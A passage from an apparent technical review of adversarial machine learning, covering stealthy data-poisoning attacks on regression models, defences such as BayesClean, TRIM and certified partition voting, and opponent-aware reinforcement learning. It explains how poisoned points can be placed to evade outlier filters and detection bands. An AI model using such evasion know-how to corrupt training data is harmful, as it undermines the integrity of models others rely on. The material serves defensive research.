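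2Φ(δ/2) − 1 ≤ 0.05/0.95

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The left side is the total variation distance between the two clean distributions, the amount of probability by which they differ. The condition allows δ up to 0.132. Any method must then give the same answer in both situations, and that answer is at least 0.066 away from one of the two true means. ∎

The median errs by at most 0.066 under these conditions, and Huber showed in 1964 that no estimator can guarantee a smaller error. To do better, the defender needs information about the attacker. If she believes that he planted 5% of the values, all above the centre, she can use the 47.5th percentile instead of the median. If she is right, this recovers the true mean exactly, however far above the centre he planted them. If nobody attacked, her estimate is −0.06. If he planted them below the centre, it is −0.13, twice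 the median's worst error. Similarly, ARA can reduce error when its forecast of the attacker is right, but increase it when the forecast is wrong.

### Stealthy poisoning in regression

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested what happens when an attacker deliberately plants points that don't stand out. Their attacker maximises

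α × (the model's error on clean data) − (1 − α) × (the risk of detection)

after scaling the two parts to similar sizes. The measure of detection risk is lowest when a batch of planted points lies one residual standard deviation above the clean regression line, or the same distance below it. At α = 1 he cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. He knows the training data and the model but not the defence. Finding the best points is strongly NP-hard, so the attack follows gradients to a locally good solution.

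The experiments covered loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, with between 253 and 9,868 training records. The attacker controlled up to 45% of the data, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue is realistic when the data come from thousands of identical sensors with the same security flaw. They averaged the results over ten random splits and measured how much each defence reduced the test error compared with no defence.

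Stealthier attacks did less damage to an unprotected model, but most of the defences failed against them. At α = 0.1, linear regressions protected by TRIM, Huber's loss or SEVER mostly had larger errors than unprotected ones. Huber's loss did poorly at every level of stealth on all datasets except appliances. Even at α = 1, some defences helped only when the attacker controlled less than about 15% of the data. Small neural networks were even harder to protect.

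These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the defences that need to know the share of bad records, because the study had them reject 40% of the data throughout. When the true share is 5%, they discard clean records making up at least 35% of the dataset, which may do more harm than a stealthy attack. When the true share is 45%, even a filter that removes only planted records leaves one for every 11 clean ones. The study therefore shows that a badly wrong guess at the share can make these defences harmful, but not how well they would work with a good guess. In one synthetic example, TRIM had the exact number of planted points and still began to fail when their share reached about 24%.

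### BayesClean

The same study proposes a defence named BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear regression to all the data, including the planted points, and learns the noise level along with the coefficients. For each input it then computes the mean and variance of the prediction. Planted points that disagree with the clean data raise the estimated noise, which widens the band around the prediction. BayesClean accepts records within half a predictive standard deviation of the mean, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5, and rejects the rest. In the experiments it also dropped the flagged records. (The printed rule compares the absolute size of the outcome with the upper edge of the band, which would let through many outcomes far below the prediction. The explanation in the text describes a band on both sides.)

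BayesClean was competitive at low poisoning rates and did better than most rivals when the attacker controlled more than 20% to 30% of the data, including under stealthy attacks. DUTI, which checks the data against a small trusted set, also did well except on Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted records.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute BayesClean's performance under heavy poisoning to its use of uncertainty. They also list as an advantage that the defender doesn't have to guess how many records are bad. But the width of the band is a strong assumption. If the residuals are normally distributed and there has been no attack, a band of half a standard deviation on each side keeps only 38% of the records. BayesClean may therefore do well under heavy poisoning partly because it rejects more data than methods that reject at most 40%.

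In the example with 95 clean values, one pass of the BayesClean rule lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.31 when the planted values are at 10, and from 0.10 to 0.09 when they are at 2. It removes all the planted values in both cases. An error remains because the rule centres its band on the poisoned mean and so also removes more low clean values than high ones.

BayesClean has no model of the attacker, and it produces one cleaned dataset instead of a distribution over possible ones. The study did not test an attack designed against BayesClean. An attacker who knew the rule could place his points just inside the band. Each point would do less damage there, but BayesClean would keep them all.

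### Certified defences

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) gave an approximate upper limit on the damage that attackers could do even if they knew the defence. The defender removes outliers by a fixed rule and then trains as usual. The method limits the loss over a broad family of attacks, and it also constructs an attack that often comes close to the limit. Two image datasets were fairly resilient, but adding 3% poisoned reviews could raise a sentiment classifier's error from 12% to 23%. The limit is approximate because it assumes a large dataset in which outliers among the clean records have little effect.

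The same researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, then found stronger attacks. They got past several common outlier filters by placing poisoned points close together, so that each looked normal beside its neighbours. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error on the sentiment task to 29%, and on a spam dataset from 3% to 24%.

Levine and Feizi later obtained exact certificates in a different way. They split the training data into many separate parts by a fixed rule, train one network on each, and take a majority vote. A planted or deleted record affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 80 of 100 networks choose one class and 15 another, an attacker who plants or deletes up to 32 records cannot change the outcome, whatever the planted records contain. On MNIST, this method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 planted images. On CIFAR-10, where networks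 need more data to learn the task, it certified at least half against only nine.

A Bayesian could make decisions in the same way, by computing a posterior and a preferred action from each part. In the radon example, Naveiro and colleagues reversed a regulator's decision by deleting seven of 919 records. The Bayesian could split that survey into 30 parts of about 31 homes each. Her decision would be safe against any seven deletions only if at least 23 of the 30 parts favoured the same action. The samples are so small, and the decision was so close even on the clean data, that the vote would probably be nearer to even, and she would get no certificate.

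## How can a reinforcement learner plan around an opponent?

A bank's fraud monitor makes decisions every day, and fraudsters change their methods when they see what gets through. ACRA covers a single decision and leaves repeated play to future work. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) addressed repeated play by adding an ARA forecast to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

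### Where ordinary Q-learning goes wrong

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states s and a set of actions a. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The agent chooses actions to maximize the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

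Q-learning finds good actions without knowing those probabilities. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a), the total reward she expects if she takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. When she receives a reward r and arrives in state s', she updates one entry:

Q(s,a) := (1−α) Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ max over a' of Q(s',a') )

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The table converges to the right values if she keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α slowly enough. But convergence also requires each action in a given state to have a fixed distribution of consequences. Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an MDP therefore cannot account for another agent that adapts.

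Suppose one of two boxes pays +50 and the other −50, and an opponent puts the prize in whichever box the learner has chosen less often lately. If the learner values a box at 50, ignores future rewards and uses a learning rate of α = 0.1, its estimate falls below zero only after seven straight losses. The opponent can move the prize much faster than that.

### Adding the opponent's move

Gallego and colleagues' model, the threatened Markov decision process (TMDP), consists of:

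- the states s
- the learner's actions a
- the opponent's actions b
- the probabilities of the next state, given s, a and b
- the learner's own reward r(s,a,b)
- her belief p_A(b|s) about what the opponent will do in each state

The opponent's reward isn't part of the model, though she may need it to form her belief. Her table now has an entry for each pair of actions, and the update averages future value over the belief:

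Q(s,a,b) := (1−α) Q(s,a,b) + α ( r + γ max over a' of E[ Q(s',a',b') ] ), with b' drawn from p_A(b'|s')

To choose an action in s, she averages Q(s,a,b) over p_A(b|s) and picks the a with the highest average. She occasionally takes a random action to keep learning.

Suppose a fraud monitor can inspect a batch of transactions or pass it, and a fraudster can attack or wait. The monitor's current estimates for the next state are:

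| | Fraudster attacks | Fraudster waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 10 | 4 |
| Pass | −20 | 8 |

If she puts the chance of an attack at 25%, inspecting is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 and passing is worth 1. The next state is therefore worth 5.5. Say she has just inspected during an attack, earned 9, and had valued that pair of actions at 6. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new value is

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (9 + 0.9 × 5.5) = 6.795

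The maximum is outside the average because the defender has to act before she sees the attacker's move. Inspecting is better when the chance of an attack exceeds about 12%.

The update converges if the opponent's policy is fixed and the learner knows it. If the entries of two tables differ by at most D, so do their averages over b' and the maxima of those averages. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γD, so repeated updates shrink any error towards zero. The proof doesn't cover an opponent who learns, which is the case that motivated the model.

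The belief p_A(b|s) also doesn't depend on the action she is about to take. ACRA's forecast has the same limitation. Her choice can influence the opponent's later moves only if the state records it.

### Three ways to form the belief

The simplest forecast counts the opponent's past actions. If the learner starts with a Dirichlet prior, which acts like αⱼ imaginary observations of each action j, and has seen that action hⱼ times, her forecast is

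p(bⱼ) = (αⱼ + hⱼ) / Σₖ (αₖ + hₖ)

Counting past actions works well against an opponent whose behavior doesn't change. For one whose behavior does, Gallego and colleagues multiply all the old counts by a factor λ before adding each new observation, so the total weight approaches 1/(1−λ), or five observations when λ = 0.8. If the fraudster attacks on two days in a row after 98 quiet ones, a learner who discounts old observations this way puts the chance of another attack at 36% and inspects. A learner who weights all 100 days equally, starting from one imaginary observation of each action, puts it at 3% and doesn't inspect. But discounting makes forecasts less accurate against a steady opponent. If he always attacks with probability 25%, the discounting learner's forecast keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, no matter how long she plays.

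A second approach models the opponent as a Q-learner. In level-k thinking, a level-0 player ignores his opponent's reasoning, a level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent, and so on. A level-2 learner therefore expects a level-1 opponent, who forecasts her moves by counting her past moves. In each round she uses his rewards to update her estimate of his Q-table, predicts his action from that estimate, and uses the prediction as p_A(b|s) in her own update.

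This requires knowing the opponent's rewards, which the papers assume the learner can observe after each round. In the box game, they instead assume that the opponent gains what the learner loses. ARA usually represents uncertainty about an opponent's preferences with a random utility, but the experiments don't include one.

The third approach keeps several opponent models and learns which one fits. Each model predicts the opponent's next action, and the learner adds one to the count of every model that was right. Gallego and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating, but the method learns far more slowly than Bayes' rule would for an opponent of one fixed type. Suppose two models start with a count of one, and over ten rounds the first is right every time and the second five times. The counts are then 11 and 6, which gives the first model a probability of 65%. If each model gave its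 predicted action a 95% probability, the odds in favor of the first model under Bayes' rule would be about 2.5 million to one. Slow learning is an advantage if the opponent may switch types.

### What the game-theoretic algorithms assume

Older extensions of Q-learning also keep a table over pairs of actions, but replace the forecast with an assumption about how the opponent plays. Littman's minimax-Q assumes that he wants the opposite of what she wants. The value of a state is the most she can guarantee by randomising:

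V(s) = max over π of min over b of Σₐ π(a) Q(s,a,b)

where π(a) is her probability of choosing a. A linear program solves this at every step.

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) presents Nash-Q, which allows for players whose goals are not directly opposed. Nash-Q assumes that both players will play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the current Q-values, so the learner has to track the opponent's Q-values as well as its own. Hu and Wellman proved that it converges under restrictions on those games, and found that it could converge even when the restrictions failed. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) introduces friend-or-foe-Q, which requires the learner to know in advance whether the other player is helping or opposing it.

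In the fraud example, the methods value the next state as follows:

| Method | Assumed opponent | Value |
|---|---|---|
| TMDP | attacks with probability 25% | 5.5 |
| Minimax-Q, or friend-or-foe-Q with a foe | wants her to do badly | 4.7 |
| Friend-or-foe-Q with a friend | picks what is best for her | 10 |
| Nash-Q | plays an equilibrium | depends on his values |

A minimax-Q learner inspects 82% of the time and earns 4.7 whatever the fraudster does. The TMDP learner always inspects and earns 5.5 if her forecast is right, but only 4 if he never attacks. If she wrongly decides that attacks are rare, she lets everything through and risks a payoff of −20.

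Littman's experiment shows how much randomising can help. He trained players for a million steps on a simple soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. He then froze each player's policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q players still won 35% and 37.5% of their games, below the 50% an optimal player would win. The Q-learning players won none, largely because every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence.

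A TMDP learner's actions are also predictable, apart from her occasional random moves. Training a challenger against her frozen policy would be equivalent to an adaptive attack on a classifier, but neither of the two main TMDP papers reports such a test.

### Repeated matrix games

The 2018 experiments began with three two-player games, each repeated 20,000 times. The learner used counting, and her opponent was an ordinary Q-learner. Gallego and colleagues compared this pairing with two ordinary Q-learners playing each other. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the learner's action comes first.

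| Game | Learner's rewards for CC, CD, DC, DD | Two Q-learners | Counting learner against Q-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1, −3, 0, −2 | unstable | settles on DD |
| Stag hunt | 2, 0, 1, 1 | switches between CC and DD | settles on CC |
| Chicken | 0, −2, 1, −4 | keeps cycling | settles on DC |

Counting made play more stable in all three games and gave the learner its best outcome in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, the learner settled on an equilibrium that is worse for both players than cooperation.

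A further test used tit-for-tat, a strategy that repeats the other player's last move. A learner who counts her opponent's moves but has no memory of the previous round treats his move as independent of her own, so defecting always looks one point better and both end up defecting. When the state included the previous moves, she could account for how her moves affected his, and she learned to cooperate. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.96, permanent cooperation is worth −25 to her, while permanent defection is worth −48.

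### The friend-or-foe gridworld

The two boxes come from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that Leike and co-workers published in 2017. The opponent keeps a running estimate of how often the learner picks each box, giving recent choices more weight, and puts the prize in the one he thinks less likely. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, report these approximate rewards per round for a version with no room to cross:

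| Learner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | −20 |
| Level 1, counting with forgetting | 0 |
| Level 2 | 40 |

In the full version, the learner has to walk to a box and loses 1 for each step. The ordinary Q-learner did even worse than before, while the level-2 learner still earned positive rewards. The level-2 learner's average reward was between 41 and 49 across a wide range of learning rates when at most a tenth of its early moves were random. When half were random, the average fell to about 15 and varied greatly between runs.

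Gallego and colleagues call the method robust because the opponent wasn't the Q-learner that the level-2 learner had assumed. But this opponent is easy to beat. After the first round, a player who alternates between the boxes finds the prize every time, however quickly the opponent's estimate adapts, because his estimate always leans towards her latest choice. An ordinary Q-learner that remembered its own last choice could probably learn to alternate too. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of modelling the opponent from the benefit of remembering one's own moves.

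The learner also assumed essentially the right goals for her opponent. Two variants changed his assumed rewards from ±50 to ±1 or to 0 and 1, with similar results. All three scales describe an opponent with the same preferences, so the variants don't test what happens when she misjudges what he wants.

### Reasoning at the wrong level

In the box game, an error of one level reverses the best choice. Suppose the learner has mostly been choosing box 1:

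- A level-1 opponent expects her to choose box 1 again and puts the prize in box 2.
- A level-2 learner anticipates this and chooses box 2.
- A level-2 opponent anticipates that and puts the prize in box 1.
- A level-3 learner therefore chooses box 1, which is wrong if he is really at level 1.

In the experiments, two level-2 players each split their choices evenly between the two boxes, and the average reward was 0. A level-3 learner exploited a level-2 opponent but failed against a level-1 opponent because she overestimated his foresight. A learner who kept both a level-1 and a level-2 model of the opponent avoided this failure and assigned most of the probability to the correct model.

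Very high levels may not matter much if the opponents are human. In their overview of ARA, Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. An automated attacker needn't have this limit.

Higher levels take more computation because each one adds another Q-table to update, but the increase is not prohibitive. The box-game experiment took 10.9 seconds with an ordinary Q-learner and 18.6, 25.7 and 34.5 seconds with learners at levels 1, 2 and 3.

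### Several opponents and larger tables

The size of each table is a more serious problem, because the table has an entry for every combination of state, learner's action and opponents' actions. With M opponents who each have n actions, the number of entries grows in proportion to nᴹ. Forecasting each opponent separately and multiplying the probabilities makes the belief much smaller, but the Q-table still covers every combination.

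Gallego and colleagues tested learners against two attackers in a resource-allocation game, a version of Colonel Blotto. Each learner had two units of defence to distribute over three positions. Both attackers tracked the learner's choices and attacked the position they estimated it was least likely to defend. The learner scored 1 for outnumbering the attackers at a position under attack, −1 for being outnumbered and 0 for a draw. The counting learner lost less than an ordinary Q-learner.

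The two attackers followed the same rule, so they always struck the same place. A learner who treats them as independent, and gives each a one-third chance of striking each position, puts the chance of a joint attack at only one third. Real attackers who share tools or information could cause the same error, which matters because a joint attack takes more units to stop.

For games with many states, the learner can replace the Q-table with a function. In the Coin Game, two players race to pick up two coins. On a 5 × 5 grid, an ordinary Q-table needs about 1.6 million entries, and a joint table covering both players' actions needs 6.25 million. A linear function of the positions can replace the joint table with 1,600 numbers. Using this function, a level-2 learner did better than the ordinary Q-learner it played against. Using a neural network instead of the linear function did not significantly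 improve the results.

### Opponents who try to steer the learner

A later revision of the 2019 paper adds comparisons with more recent algorithms. In the repeated game of chicken, the learner faced WoLF-PHC, which adapts faster when it is losing, and LOQA, which chooses its actions partly to influence what the other player learns.

WoLF-PHC exploited a level-1 learner but lost to a level-2 learner. Against LOQA, the level-1 learner gave way and received −2 per round, while LOQA received 1. The level-2 learner predicted that LOQA would give way, but LOQA never did, so both defected and received −4. A learner that chose between opponent models correctly predicted that LOQA would keep defecting, so it gave way and received −2.

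Giving way is the best reply to an opponent who will always defect. But an opponent who knows that the learner adapts this way has a reason to keep defecting until she gives way. The opponent is then in the position the defender held in the earlier classifier examples, where she gained by committing to a filter and letting spammers adapt to it.

The revision also compares the mixture of opponent models with MBOM, a similar method from 2022. The test was matching pennies, in which the learner scores 1 if the two actions match and −1 if they don't. Both methods scored about 0.45 against a fixed opponent. Against a simple learning opponent, the mixture scored 0.42 and MBOM 0.37. Against an opponent who reasoned about the learner, the mixture scored 0.86 and MBOM 0.14. The game has only two actions and no changing state, so these results may not carry over to larger problems.

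Gallego and colleagues left out minimax-Q, Nash-Q and friend-or-foe-Q because these methods rely on common knowledge of payoffs, directly opposed interests, or knowing whether the other player is a friend or foe. But in the box game, the level-2 learner also assumed directly opposed interests. Minimax-Q could therefore have played that game, and would have averaged about 0 by choosing at random. Including it would have shown how far above or below that guaranteed average a learner scores when it relies on a good or bad forecast of its opponent.

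### When the opponent's moves are hidden

All these methods assume that the learner sees the opponent's action after each round. Gallego and colleagues argue that logs and forensic evidence usually reveal attacks eventually. But a bank that passes a fraudulent payment may never find out. Suppose fraudsters attack 25% of batches, and the monitor inspects 40% of all batches at random and records every missed attack as no attack. She will estimate the attack rate at 10%. Given the values in the earlier table, she should then stop inspecting, and she will see no more attacks.

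If an opponent's strategy never changes and his moves are visible, a learner can eventually work it out by counting how often he makes each move in each situation. She can't keep these counts when he has private information, such as cards that nobody else sees, because she can't tell which situation he was in when he acted. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) shows that existing methods can misjudge even an unchanging opponent in small two-player games.

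A learner may see an opponent's moves but not his rewards. *Variational Stochastic Games* (2025) estimates each opponent's reward function by looking for one that implies behaviour matching his past moves. These estimates could replace the observed rewards that level-k learning requires, though different reward functions can often explain the same behaviour.

In *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026) apply ARA to a traveller who must infer from her own payoffs whether an opponent has interfered. She moves through a network, pays to cross each link and collects a payoff the first time she reaches each node. Before each move, the opponent can cut the payoff at one neighbouring node by 30%. He either targets the best node or expects her to avoid it and targets the second best. A low payoff may mean that he interfered or that her estimate was too high, so she updates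 her beliefs about both.

In simulations on 100 random 6 × 6 grids, the average total reward was about 70 without an opponent and 30 to 40 with one. Allowing for an opponent raised the reward by nearly 5 when one existed and lowered it by about as much when none did. A traveller choosing between these two strategies should therefore allow for an opponent when she thinks the probability that one exists is above roughly one half.

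She could avoid choosing in advance by adding "no opponent" as a third type and learning from the payoffs. She would learn slowly with the paper's updating rule, though, because it resembles counting successful models. If she starts with no view on which of the two types she faces and the first payoff makes one of them 80% likely, the rule raises her average belief in that type only to 60%. Such slow updating would be reasonable if the opponent might change type at every step, but in the simulations he kept the same type throughout.
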